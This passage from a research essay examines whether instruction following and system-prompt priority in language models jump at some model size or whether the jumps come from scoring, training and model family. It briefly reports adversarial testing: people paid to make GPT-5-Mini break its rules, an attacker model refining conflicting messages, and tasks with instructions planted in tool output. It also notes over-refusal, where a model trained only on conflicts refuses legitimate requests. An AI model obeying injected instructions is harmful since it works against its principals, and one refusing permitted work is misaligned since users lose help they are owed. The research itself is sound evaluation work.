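At 160 rules, no essay was perfect, so the strict score was zero wherever the rules were placed, but adherence still varied with placement. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user message raised adherence by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for Qwen 35B. It lowered adherence by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash and 1.8 for Qwen 27B, and made no clear difference for Sonnet 5. The experiment had no conflicting instructions, so it cannot show which source a model would follow in a conflict. It also compared too few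 model sizes to show much about scale.

### Failures that come together

The formula pⁿ can also underestimate how many replies follow every rule, because when failures cluster in a few replies, more of the others are perfect. With some formats, Gemini Flash often returned no essay, only what appeared to be a fragment of its own rule-checking, which breaks many rules at once. Suppose a model follows all ten rules in half of its replies and each rule only 60 percent of the time in the other half. It follows 80 percent of rules on average, but about 50 percent of its replies pass, compared with the 11 percent that pⁿ predicts.

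Failures seem to cluster strongly in practice. *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as coding agents that received compatible instructions from system prompts, users, project files and tools. Tasks averaged about 33 checks. The models passed between 80 and 86 percent of the checks, but passed every check on only 10 to 28 percent of the tasks. If failures were independent, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, would have fully passed under 1 percent of tasks. The benchmark excluded checks that did not apply to a given attempt, so the effective number was below 33, but it would have to be about eight for independent failures to produce a 28 percent pass rate.

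Failed checks cluster in the same tasks more for some models than for others, which can change how models compare. ChatGLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2 both passed about 80 percent of checks, but ChatGLM fully passed 13 percent of tasks and MiniMax 10 percent. The source of the instructions can matter too. MiniMax-M2.1 passed 92 percent of checks in one coding tool and 83 percent in another, but it fully passed only 15 percent of tasks in the first, compared with 19 percent in the second.

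This is a reason to be cautious about explanations that rely on multiplication alone. *SWE-IF* (2025), another test of coding instructions, reports that most advanced models score below 50 when a task has three or more instructions, and attributes the fall to the probabilities of following each instruction multiplying together. Three independent instructions would give a pass rate below 50 percent only if the model followed each one less than about 79 percent of the time, which has to be checked for each model. Scoring each rule separately, as the analysis of Qwen3.5 models below does, removes the need to assume independence, although it still marks each rule as pass or fail.

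### Where cuts enter tests of conflicts and personas

A tester can introduce an apparent threshold at several points, often without presenting the choice as part of the scoring:

- A questionnaire may record only the answer a model ranks first. Suppose there are two options, and larger models give the in-character one a probability of 10, 30, 48 and 52 percent. The recorded answer stays the same for three sizes and changes at the fourth, after the smallest step.
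- A strict benchmark passes a prompt only if the reply meets every requirement. Conflict compliance has a small version of this built in, because a reply that tries to satisfy both instructions gets the same zero as one that simply obeys the user.
- Another model may grade replies on a scale, which the tester then cuts in two. On the three-level scale that Lu and colleagues used for roles, counting only the top level would fail a convincing lawyer who once mentions being an AI, along with a model that never attempted the role.
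- Researchers may discard a whole questionnaire because of one invalid answer. With 40 questions, a model that gives valid answers 95 percent of the time completes only 13 percent of questionnaires. At 99.5 percent, it completes 82 percent. A small improvement in formatting could then look like the sudden arrival of a measurable personality.
- A test may require success on every attempt or every turn. A model with a 5 percent chance of slipping out of character on each turn has a 40 percent chance of getting through an 18-turn conversation without a slip. With a 1 percent chance per turn, that rises to 83 percent.

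The number of attempts that must succeed can even change which model scores higher. *Bank-World* (2026) gave models 25 banking tasks, with eight attempts at each, and estimated the chance that several attempts would all succeed. In one setting, a Gemini model scored 24 percent and a Grok model 16 percent when two attempts had to succeed. When all eight had to succeed, Gemini scored 0 percent and Grok 4 percent. The reversal depends on a single task that Grok passed all eight times, so a strict score can reflect very little data.

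### When a smoother score misleads

Replacing pass/fail marks with a continuous measure has its own problems, and some of the clearest evidence comes from Schaeffer's later work. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five model families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. They followed each question through the steps that turn a model's probabilities into a score.

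On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer rose reliably with training compute. The correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions. Dividing the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of all the listed options reduced that share to about 40 percent. Marking the top-ranked option right or wrong weakened the relationship further, and the Brier score, although continuous, did not restore it.

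Whether a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly depends partly on how it spreads probability over the wrong options. If it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 and spreads the other 0.6 evenly over three wrong ones, it answers correctly. If it puts the whole 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. The effects of shifting probability between wrong options do not cancel out over many questions, because a shift matters only when one of those options is nearly as probable as the correct answer.

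Conflict trials have the same structure, with one reply that obeys the system prompt and another that obeys the user. Suppose a small model gives the first reply a probability of 10 percent and the second 5 percent, while a larger model gives them 30 and 50 percent. A researcher who tracked only the first reply would report a threefold improvement, even though the larger model favors the user and the small one favored the system prompt. A continuous measure of conflict compliance needs to include both probabilities.

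The choice of continuous measure can also reverse a trend. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, had 28 models forecast quantities in simulated strategy games, such as the size of a treasury or a population. Each forecast gave five points of a probability distribution. The researchers scored the forecasts in two ways. The first took a single cutoff, such as whether the treasury would exceed its earlier level, and squared the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The second, the continuous ranked probability score, adds up that squared difference over every possible cutoff:

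CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the result will be z or less, y is the actual result, and the bracketed term is 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better.

On the four quantities prone to decline, the single-cutoff score for long-range forecasts improved with general capability (rank correlation +0.50), but the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) for the same forecasts got worse (−0.50). More capable models detected growth and raised their highest estimates accordingly, which made their forecasts far too high when growth stopped. The single-cutoff score missed this because it doesn't measure how far off a forecast is.

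CRPS may not be the right score either, because it is measured in the units of the forecast, so a few enormous overestimates can dominate a model's average. In a related test on real data, Claude Opus 4.6 gave middle estimates for Brazilian hyperinflation about seven million times too high. Merrill and colleagues also ranked models by an index of benchmark results, not by size, but in a smaller comparison the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 made worse long-range forecasts of simulated epidemics than the 70-billion one. A persona test could produce a similar reversal if larger models slipped out of character less often but strayed further when they did.

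Some jumps persist under continuous scoring. Wei and colleagues found that scores with partial credit still jumped on four tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation. The translation result is doubtful, because Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed in simulations that BLEU, a standard translation score, falls steeply when the error rate rises only slightly. The turning point in Du and colleagues' exam results and the split between training runs in Zhao and colleagues' experiments are harder to attribute to scoring. Berti and colleagues also describe a 2025 study in which Gu and colleagues trained models on web text mixed with synthetic biographies. The models' knowledge of the biographies changed abruptly with model size, even when the researchers measured it by loss, and with the proportion of biographies in the training data.

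## The case that training and model family matter more than size

Better training seems to greatly lower the minimum size a language model needs to follow instructions, which is evidence against a fixed threshold. In 2021, Google researchers reported that models needed tens of billions of parameters to benefit from instruction training. Within two years, others had found the same benefit in models a small fraction of that size. In later experiments on conflicting instructions, training a small model on a few thousand examples could help it more than making it three times as large.

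### A threshold that moved

Instruction tuning is the part of post-training that trains a model on many tasks written as instructions. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote 62 existing datasets in this form and tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on them to produce FLAN. They tested it on types of task left out of tuning, so a model tested on translation had not been tuned on any translation. Without worked examples in the prompt, FLAN beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Models tuned on the same tasks without written instructions did much worse.

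Wei and colleagues then repeated the tuning on models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. It improved performance on unseen types of task in the two largest models and reduced it in the other three. They suggested that learning roughly 40 training tasks might use up a small model's capacity, whereas a large model would have room left to learn how to follow instructions in general. Wei also led the 2022 paper on emergent abilities, which listed instruction following as emerging at 68 billion parameters.

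The 2022 paper also mentioned two exceptions. Another group had produced similar behavior in an 11-billion-parameter model. OpenAI had used human feedback to train InstructGPT, and human raters judged the 1.3-billion-parameter version better than much larger models.

The pattern soon largely reversed. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that instruction tuning helped models ranging from 77 million to 540 billion parameters. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) found that tuning helped Meta's LLaMA models at every size, starting at 7 billion parameters, and that the smallest improved most relative to their starting performance. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) compared models with and without tuning on a set of maths problems, counting a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. Tuning raised the share of problems a 3-billion-parameter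 Llama 3 model solved from 29 to 67 percent, but large models often did as well without it.

The capacity explanation has not held up well either. *The Flan Collection* (2023) describes tuning five sizes of Google's T5 model on anywhere from 8 to more than 1,800 tasks. Adding tasks kept improving performance on unseen ones at every size except the smallest, which has under 100 million parameters. Even a T5 with about 250 million parameters improved, though 1,800 tasks should have overwhelmed it if 40 could fill up an 8-billion-parameter model. Capacity did seem to matter for tasks included in the training, where performance peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, though less in larger models.

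The models in these studies differed in more than size. T5 has a different architecture from FLAN, of a kind that usually does better after tuning, and LLaMA learned from different text. There may also be a lower limit on size. *CLASS-IT* (2025) reports that instruction tuning helped very small models trained on a humanlike amount of language if they then received further training on a specific task, but the benefit was less clear without it. That could be due to how little text they had seen as much as to their size. The 68-billion figure, at least, described one tuning method applied to one model family.

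### Teaching priority without adding parameters

Learning to follow instructions does not by itself teach a model whose instructions come first. A direct way to test the effect of training is to fine-tune a model on conflicts and compare it with its earlier self, since the number of parameters stays the same. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, did this at OpenAI with GPT-5-Mini. They define correct behavior as a procedure that starts with B₀, the set of all possible replies, and goes through the roles in order of priority. If Cᵢ is the set of replies that satisfy the instructions from role i, then

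Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they do not

For example, if the system message requires JSON, a user's request to include the word "kiwi" still applies, but a request for plain prose does not.

The training tasks used simple high-priority instructions, so that failures would come from ranking instructions wrongly and not from difficulty, and short programs checked compliance. A second model wrote the conflicting messages, tried them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised any that failed to make it break the high-priority instructions. Since a model could score well by refusing everything, the training also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, such as a request for a password that the system message said was not confidential.

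Training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests from 84.1 to 94.1 percent, removing almost two-thirds of the failures. In a separate set of conversations, its score rose from 83 to 95 percent on conflicts between developers and users but stayed at 86 percent on conflicts between system and developer messages. People paid to make the model break its rules succeeded on 36 percent of tasks before training and 12 percent after. Its scores on science and maths questions hardly changed, but its win rate in chat comparisons with o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71 to 66 percent.

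When trained without the harmless requests, the model scored slightly higher on conflicts, at 95.7 percent, but its score for answering legitimate requests dropped from 95.0 to 83.1. A model that refuses too much can therefore still score high on conflict trials.

Guo and colleagues trained only one model and do not give its size. Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, trained five models with about 4 to 35 billion parameters each. They used 7,192 prompts whose system messages set rules that a program could check. In half of the prompts, another model had rewritten the user's request to clash with the rule. For example, one system message asked for at least eight highlighted sections, while the user wanted a meal plan with no special formatting. The models reasoned in writing before answering and received a reward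 if their answer followed the system message.

The table shows their scores on IHEval's conflict tasks, which differ from the training tasks. The reminder was a short note, added to the system message, that this message takes precedence over the user.

| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning and reminder | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.2 | 32.1 | 34.3 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.1 | 34.8 | 46.5 | 63.5 |
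| Qwen3-14B | 29.1 | 40.7 | 47.8 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 42.9 | 71.1 | 91.0 | 92.5 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 16.5 | 20.2 | 20.0 | 38.3 |

After training, the 4-billion-parameter model beat the untrained 14-billion one by more than nine points. The content of the training mattered. The 8-billion model scored 46.5 with only a reminder, 41.1 after training with random rewards, and 54.0 after training only on compatible instructions. Practice at following instructions could therefore account for about 7.5 points of the 17-point gain from the full training, with conflicts adding the other 9.5. The same model also went from 41 to 85 percent on conflicts in multi-turn conversations, although it had trained only on single exchanges.

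Researchers can also create training examples of conflicting instructions without using a model to write the replies. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes running two text-processing instructions as Python programs, whose outputs become the two replies a model learns to choose between.

The untrained scores also differ between models of similar size. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a Microsoft model that specializes in maths, is about as large as Qwen3-4B but scored 20, compared with 34 for Qwen3-4B, although Phi's average leaves out the tasks involving tools. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters out of 35 billion, scored 91.0 with only a reminder. When Zhang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B a similar reminder on the same benchmark, its score rose only from 14.0 to 17.1. The Qwen model has half as many parameters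 as the Llama model, so a larger size can't explain its higher score. It is also newer, has a different design and reasons before answering, and any of these differences could have contributed.

### Conflicts across model families

Zhang and colleagues ran IHEval on 13 models, including the following six pairs. The scores are averages on conflict tasks, out of 100. The Llama 3 scores leave out the tool tasks, which Llama 3 does not support.

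| Family | Smaller model | Larger model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 11.3 | 70B: 14.0 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3 | 8B: 18.1 | 70B: 24.2 | 6.1 |
| Mistral | 7B: 15.0 | Large: 29.4 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2 | 7B: 16.4 | 72B: 47.8 | 31.4 |
| Claude 3 | Haiku: 27.9 | Sonnet: 30.7 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o | mini: 44.3 | GPT-4o: 70.0 | 25.7 |

At around 70 billion parameters, Qwen2 scored more than three times as high as Llama 3.1. Newer models did not always score higher. On the seven tasks that both Llama generations attempted, Llama 3 70B averaged 24 and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 16.

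In the Llama 3.1 family, going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters improved the models' ability to do the tasks much more than their ability to prioritize instructions. The score rose by 11 points when instructions didn't conflict, four times the gain when they did. The larger model did worse on one task, in which the system message asked for the verbs in a text and the user's message asked for a Spanish translation. The 8B model scored 21.8 and the 70B model scored 0, perhaps because the larger model carried out the wrong instruction more completely.

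The Claude result depends on a single task. Haiku did better than Sonnet on five of nine tasks, but Sonnet scored 39.0 to Haiku's 1.5 at ignoring instructions planted in a tool's output. Without that task, Haiku would have averaged 31 and Sonnet 30.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o did best because OpenAI had trained it on the instruction hierarchy. Results from Geng and colleagues, who tested six models on simple formatting conflicts, fit that explanation. When a GPT model pointed out a conflict, it then obeyed the lower-priority instruction less than 1 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for Llama-70B. However, the GPT models pointed out conflicts in only 2 to 12 percent of replies, so this evidence covers a small share of their replies.

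In the same experiments, Llama-70B followed the higher-priority instruction 16 percent of the time and the 8-billion version 10 percent. GPT-4o scored 41 percent and GPT-4o-mini 46, the reverse of their order on IHEval. Their order also depended on the prompt. On the simpler prompts, GPT-4o-mini led by 54 to 31 percent when the system and user messages both contained the task, but GPT-4o led by 64 to 49 when the system message stressed that its rule must always apply. A researcher who tried only one of these prompts could have concluded that size helps or that it hurts, depending on which one.

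### Wording, type of rule and social cues

Zhang and colleagues found that stricter wording could matter more than most differences in size. In one of their tasks, the system message asked the model to translate a maths problem, while the user's message asked it to solve the problem. The models averaged 10.4 when only the user's instruction was strict and 50.6 when only the system's was. A model that reliably gave the system message priority would follow it whichever instruction was stricter.

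Models also prefer some rules to others, whoever gives them. To measure this, Geng and colleagues put two conflicting rules in the user message, without saying which had priority, and calculated

bias = (R₁ − R₂) / (R₁ + R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the shares of replies that follow each rule. A bias of 0.5 means that a model follows the first rule three times as often as the second. Many of the biases they found were larger than that, in one direction or the other. All six models preferred lowercase to capitals, more sentences to fewer, and leaving out certain keywords to including them. On length they differed, with Qwen-7B favoring short texts and Llama-8B long ones.

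Geng and colleagues gave each rule priority in half of their trials, so these preferences largely cancel out in their averages. A test that didn't do this could rank models by their preferences. For example, if the system message always asked for capitals and the user always asked for lowercase, every model would appear to ignore the system message.

They also tested social cues, attributing one rule to a chief executive and the other to an intern, or one to a paper in *Nature* and the other to a personal blog. In a third version, most experts backed one rule and a minority backed the other. The table shows how often the model followed the rule from the higher-ranking source, as a percentage of replies that followed exactly one rule.

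| Cue | Qwen-7B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| System over user | 14.4 | 23.6 | 47.5 |
| Chief executive over intern | 54.0 | 32.4 | 70.0 |
| *Nature* over blog | 57.3 | 36.8 | 73.2 |
| Majority over minority | 65.8 | 62.0 | 77.8 |

Geng and colleagues conclude that models learn about social rank during pre-training, and that it influences them more than the system and user roles they learn about in post-training. The first row does show how little those roles influenced the models. But in the social tests, both rules were in the user message and each source backed each rule equally often, so a model that ignored the cue would have scored about 50. By that standard, Qwen-7B barely responded to the chief executive, and Claude tended to side with the intern and the blog. Only majority opinion clearly swayed all three models in the expected direction.

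The first row also puts the system message at a disadvantage, because in the basic setup the user's rule came in the same message as the task. Even so, a cue of a few words can change which instruction a model follows without a change in its size.

### How far a system prompt reaches into a network

The studies above measured what models wrote. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, measured how much a system prompt changes the processing inside a model. They ran 17 models on 100 questions, with each of 20 system prompts and with none. At every layer, they compared the model's internal values with and without the prompt, using a similarity measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA). It equals 1 when two sets of values match apart from rotation and rescaling, and 0 when they have nothing in common. They then defined

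penetration = layers with average CKA below 0.95 / all layers

In the Qwen2.5 family, penetration increased with size and then leveled off. The last column follows from the other two.

| Qwen2.5 model | Layers | Penetration | Affected layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 3.6% | 1 |
| 3B | 36 | 13.9% | 5 |
| 7B | 28 | 17.9% | 5 |
| 14B | 48 | 18.8% | 9 |
| 32B | 64 | 19.4% | about 12 |
| 72B | 80 | 20.1% | about 16 |

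Usama and Chang write that beyond "a critical capacity threshold", the Qwen architecture limits how far system prompts spread through the network. This threshold, at around 14 billion parameters, is where the spread stops growing, not where it jumps or a new ability appears. They acknowledge that the uncertainty ranges for the three largest models overlap, and describe the trend as a gradual flattening.

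The largest step, from 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, amounts to four more layers falling below 0.95. A layer at 0.951 counts as unaffected and one at 0.949 as affected, so penetration is itself a form of binary scoring. With a cutoff of 0.90, the smallest Qwen model would have no affected layers, while with a cutoff of 0.99, every model up to 14 billion parameters would have at least 10 percent of its layers affected. Changing the cutoff hardly changes the order of the models, but it can change the size of the steps between them. The 3 and 7 billion parameter models both have five affected layers, so penetration increases between them only because the larger model has fewer layers in total.

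Family made a bigger difference than size. Among models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, penetration ranged from 17.9 percent in Qwen2.5 to 68.8 percent in OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. That gap of 51 points is about three times the increase from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, which has 48 times as many parameters. In Google's Gemma models, a new generation also changed penetration far more than extra size did. The first Gemma model with 2 billion parameters had a penetration of 33.3 percent, compared with 46.2 percent for the Gemma 2 model of the same size and 45.2 percent for the Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters.

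Penetration in the models that Usama and Chang group as LLaMA was 35.7 percent at 3 billion parameters, 59.4 at 8 billion and 64.2 at 70 billion. The models aren't strictly one family, because the smallest is from Llama 3.2, the largest is from Llama 3.1, and the middle one is Nemotron-Nano, which Nvidia built on Llama 3.1 and trained to reason. The rise from 3 to 8 billion might therefore come from Nvidia's training as much as from size. Usama and Chang also acknowledge that differences in how models format system prompts can distort comparisons.

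A system prompt can change much of a model's processing even if the model doesn't follow it when other instructions conflict with it. Llama-3.1-70B had one of the highest penetrations but scored only 14 on IHEval's conflict tasks. Qwen2-72B scored 48, and its successor, Qwen2.5-72B, had a penetration of just 20 percent. Penetration is therefore good evidence that model families process system prompts differently, but it only weakly indicates which models will obey them.

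### What size still predicts

Someone who thinks size matters can accept most of these findings and reply that larger models still do better within a family. The larger model had the higher average in all six IHEval pairs, by 31 points in Qwen2. Scores for Zheng and colleagues' Qwen3 models rose with size, from 4 to 8 to 14 billion parameters, both before and after training. Training narrowed the gap between the smallest and largest from 13 points to 9. Among Balp-Straffon and colleagues' Gemma 4 models, the larger the model, the more weight it gave system messages.

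The training raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score by 22.9 points. Without it, going from 4 to 14 billion parameters added 13.5 points, or about 7.5 points per doubling. If that trend continued, an untrained model would need about three doublings, to a little over 30 billion parameters, to match the trained 4-billion model. This estimate is crude because it relies on two models, and most of the increase between them came before 8 billion.

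Training can therefore move a practical cutoff even if size still has an effect. A company that needed a score of 50 on these tasks could not have used any of the three Qwen3 models with only a reminder, but after training it could have used even the smallest. A cutoff reported for one family may not apply to the next generation, or to the same models after more fine-tuning.

Within a family, these results show the direction of the trend more clearly than its shape, because IHEval covers only two sizes for most families. The Qwen3.5 results are useful because they cover more sizes and score each requirement separately, which is necessary to distinguish a steady rise from a jump.

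## Whether the jump in instruction following survives finer scoring

In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) told models to answer reading questions wrongly. On questions they got right when asked normally, Qwen3.5 models with 2 billion parameters or fewer almost always gave the right answer again, while the 27-billion-parameter model almost always gave a wrong one, as instructed. The change looks abrupt in percentages. In log-odds, most of it becomes a steady increase, but a bend remains near 2 billion parameters. If the bend is real, it is some of the best evidence for a genuine threshold in instruction following.

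### Answering wrongly on request

Farajidizaji and Raina tested five sizes of Qwen3.5 on the same items under two kinds of instruction. Under the standard kind, the model had to give the right answer. Under the other, it had to pick a wrong option, report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or return twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. This second kind conflicted with the model's usual behavior rather than with another message, so the results bear only indirectly on conflicts between system prompts and users.

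Their main measure is the instruction-following failure rate, or IFFR. If y is the right answer, ŷₛ the model's answer under the standard instruction and ŷₙ its answer under the other one, then

IFFR = P(ŷₙ = y | ŷₛ = y)

For example, the 2-billion-parameter model correctly answered 81 percent of the questions in RACE-M, a reading test for middle-school students. When told to choose a wrong option, it still chose the right one for 98 percent of the questions it had answered correctly. This failure rate leaves out the questions a model can't answer, which makes weak and strong models easier to compare.

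The table gives the failure rates in percent, averaged over three wordings of each instruction.

| Instruction | Test items | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a wrong option | RACE-M | 95.7 | 98.0 | 80.7 | 25.1 | 4.2 |
| Pick a wrong option | ARC Challenge | 79.8 | 92.1 | 36.1 | 20.1 | 0.5 |
| Pick a wrong option | OpenBookQA | 70.6 | 83.6 | 30.8 | 15.7 | 1.4 |
| Reverse the sentiment | Social media posts | 95.7 | 89.8 | 29.5 | 20.0 | 2.7 |
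| Reverse the sentiment | Film reviews | 93.6 | 84.1 | 36.8 | 49.9 | 8.6 |
| Reverse the sentiment | Financial news | 97.7 | 94.1 | 32.5 | 57.3 | 2.4 |
| Double the answer | MAWPS | 60.8 | 24.2 | 25.2 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Double the answer | ASDiv | 60.1 | 24.2 | 29.7 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Double the answer | MultiArith | 60.7 | 21.5 | 19.9 | 5.2 | 17.7 |

Most small models could do the underlying tasks. Even the smallest labeled 82 to 93 percent of the texts correctly when asked for the true sentiment. Farajidizaji and Raina conclude that doing a task and following an instruction about it are separate abilities, and that ordinary accuracy does not show failures to follow instructions.

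### The same results in log-odds

Subtracting the failure rate from 100 percent gives the rate of compliance, which can then be converted to log-odds. The models aren't evenly spaced in size, so the change between neighbors has to be divided by the number of doublings between them:

slope = (change in log-odds) / log₂(larger size / smaller size)

| RACE-M | Compliance | Log-odds | Slope per doubling |
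|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 4.3% | −3.1 | |
| 2B | 2.0% | −3.9 | −0.6 |
| 4B | 19.3% | −1.4 | 2.4 |
| 9B | 74.9% | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 27B | 95.9% | 3.1 | 1.3 |

Instruction following improves by 17 percentage points between 2 and 4 billion parameters and by 56 points between 4 and 9 billion. In log-odds, the two steps are about the same size, so the apparent threshold between 4 and 9 billion comes from the percentage scale. The change of slope at 2 billion remains in log-odds.

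The curves for the other multiple-choice tests also bend upward there, but they climb less steadily afterwards. The slopes are −0.8, 3.0, 0.7 and 2.4 on ARC Challenge and −0.6, 2.4, 0.7 and 1.6 on OpenBookQA, another set of science questions. On the sentiment tests, compliance rises by 0.7 or 0.8 per doubling up to 2 billion parameters and by 2.2 to 3.5 between 2 and 4 billion. It then rises little or falls before climbing again.

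The slope is steepest between 2 and 4 billion parameters on all six of these tests. This agreement is weaker evidence for a threshold than six independent results would be, because all the tests use the same 2-billion and 4-billion-parameter models. If one training run turned out unusually well or badly, every curve would bend in the same place.

### What guessing does to the weakest models

A model that is told to answer wrongly but picks one of four options at random will still appear to follow the instruction 75 percent of the time, for log-odds of 1.1. The 9-billion-parameter model scored almost exactly that on RACE-M. It may have followed the instruction on three quarters of the questions, or the odd request may have led it to pick letters more or less at random. Only the largest model's failure rate is far below 25 percent on all three multiple-choice tests. An instruction with only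 one acceptable reply, such as choosing the option listed after the right one, would leave much less doubt.

Guessing also affects the bottom of the curve, where the bend is. The failure rate covers only questions that a model first answered correctly, but some of those answers were lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows some answers, guesses the rest at random, and gets a share *a* of all the questions right. Then lucky guesses make up (1 − a)/(3a) of its correct answers. If it ignores the new instruction but guesses afresh, three quarters of those lucky answers will become wrong ones. It will then seem to comply at a rate of

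(1 − a) / (4a)

without following the instruction at all. The table compares this rate with the measured one.

| Test | 0.8B: luck | 0.8B: measured | 2B: luck | 2B: measured | 4B: luck | 4B: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-M | 10.6% | 4.3% | 5.8% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| ARC Challenge | 13.5% | 20.3% | 6.1% | 7.9% | 2.3% | 63.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 18.5% | 29.4% | 9.4% | 16.4% | 4.0% | 69.2% |

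For the two smallest models, luck could account for all of the compliance on RACE-M and more than half of it on the other tests. Compliance due to luck should fall by about half between 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, because the larger model knows more answers and guesses less, and measured compliance fell by a similar proportion. The calculation probably overstates luck, since a model may make the same guess under both instructions, as the RACE-M figures suggest. Even so, the drop is poor evidence that the 2-billion model follows instructions less well than the 0.8-billion model. The 4-billion model complies far too often for luck to explain it.

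Correcting for guessing could remove the bend. If the 0.8-billion model's true compliance on RACE-M is 0.1 percent and the 2-billion model's is the measured 2 percent, the slope between them is about 2.3 per doubling, nearly the same as the next two slopes. If both true rates are about 2 percent, the line is flat and then bends sharply. The data can't distinguish these cases, because the 0.8-billion model's 4.3 percent is only about 43 questions per wording, and the 2-billion model's 2 percent is about 24.

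The sentiment tests have the same problem. With two labels, a similar calculation gives apparent compliance of (1 − a)/(2a), which is 3.5 to 10.6 percent for the smallest model. Its measured compliance was 2.3 to 6.4 percent, so it may never have reversed a label because of the instruction.

### Three wordings

Farajidizaji and Raina worded each unusual instruction in three ways. For multiple-choice questions, they told the model in one version to answer incorrectly, and in another to work out which option was correct, not select it, and select an incorrect one. On ARC Challenge, the 4-billion-parameter model's failure rate averaged 36 percent, with a standard deviation of 28 points across the wordings. Failure rates of 10, 32 and 66 percent, for example, would give those figures. Measured from the 2-billion model's average, the gain in log-odds between the two sizes would then be 4.6 for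 the wording with a 10 percent failure rate and 1.8 for the one with 66 percent.

The effect of wording could be even larger at 9 billion parameters. On financial news, the average failure rate was 57 percent with a standard deviation of 47 points, which rates of about 5, 70 and 97 percent would produce. A tester who used only one of those wordings could have concluded that the model nearly always follows the instruction or that it almost never does. The apparent decline in compliance between 4 and 9 billion parameters on this test is therefore weak evidence about the effect of size.

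Farajidizaji and Raina note that wording mattered most between 4 and 9 billion parameters, where they say models switch from ignoring the instruction to following it. But compliance varies so widely across wordings in that range partly because it is measured in percentages. An increase of 1 in log-odds raises a compliance rate of 50 percent to 73 percent, but raises a rate of 2 percent only to 5 percent. Wording could have the same effect in log-odds at every model size and still produce the widest spread in percentages where average compliance is near 50 percent.

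### Arithmetic turns at different sizes

The arithmetic results don't fit a threshold between 2 and 4 billion parameters. On all three tests, the failure rate fell from about 60 percent at 0.8 billion parameters to 21–25 percent at 2 billion. It then hardly changed or rose slightly up to 4 billion, where the other tasks improved most, and fell again at 9 billion. On MAWPS, a collection of word problems, the slopes in log-odds are 1.2, −0.1, 1.7 and −0.2. A general ability to override a habit, appearing at one model size, would not produce both patterns.

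The failure rate in these tests counts only replies that repeat the original answer, so a model that tries to double 12 and returns 23 counts as following the instruction. This may make weak models look more compliant than they are. MultiArith also provides little data on the two smallest models, which solved only about 16 and 11 of its 180 problems under the standard instruction. The largest model solved 97 percent of the 180 problems, but its failure rate was 17.7 percent, compared with 5.2 percent for the 9-billion-parameter model.

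For sentiment and arithmetic, Farajidizaji and Raina ran the smaller models themselves but used a commercial service for the 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter ones, and they could not control the service's numerical precision. Some of the irregularities between 4 and 9 billion parameters may come from this change.

### Averages and individual questions

Converting an average rate to log-odds can't recover information that pass/fail marks have discarded. The same average can come from very different behavior on individual questions. Suppose models switch abruptly from ignoring the instruction to following it, at a size that varies by question. If 2 percent of questions have switched by 2 billion parameters, 19 percent by 4 billion and 75 percent by 9 billion, the average will match the RACE-M curve, although every question jumped. The curve would look the same if the probability of following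 the instruction rose smoothly on every question, but sooner on some than on others.

Farajidizaji and Raina had the means to do better. For the multiple-choice questions, they read the scores that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D as its next token and recorded which was highest. They published only the results of these top choices. The scores themselves would give a continuous measure for each question:

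m = ln(total probability of the three wrong options / probability of the right one)

Suppose the right option's probability falls from 99 to 90 to 55 to 20 percent over four model sizes, and one wrong option receives the rest. The top choice changes only at the fourth size, while m rises at every step, from −4.6 to −2.2, −0.2 and 1.4. Values of m for the two smallest Qwen3.5 models could settle much of the argument about the bend. If m was higher at 2 billion parameters than at 0.8 billion on most questions, probability was already shifting towards the wrong options in the larger model, even though it didn't yet choose them. If m was flat up to 2 billion and rose only after that, the case for a real threshold would be much stronger.

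### Other tests of instruction following

Ordinary tests of instruction following show no similar bend in the Qwen3.5 family. IFEval checks requirements that a program can verify, such as length and keywords, and IFBench is a harder test of the same kind. Qwen, the Alibaba team that makes the models, reports scores for all five sizes. The percentages below are for what Qwen calls thinking mode, in which the models write out their reasoning before they answer.

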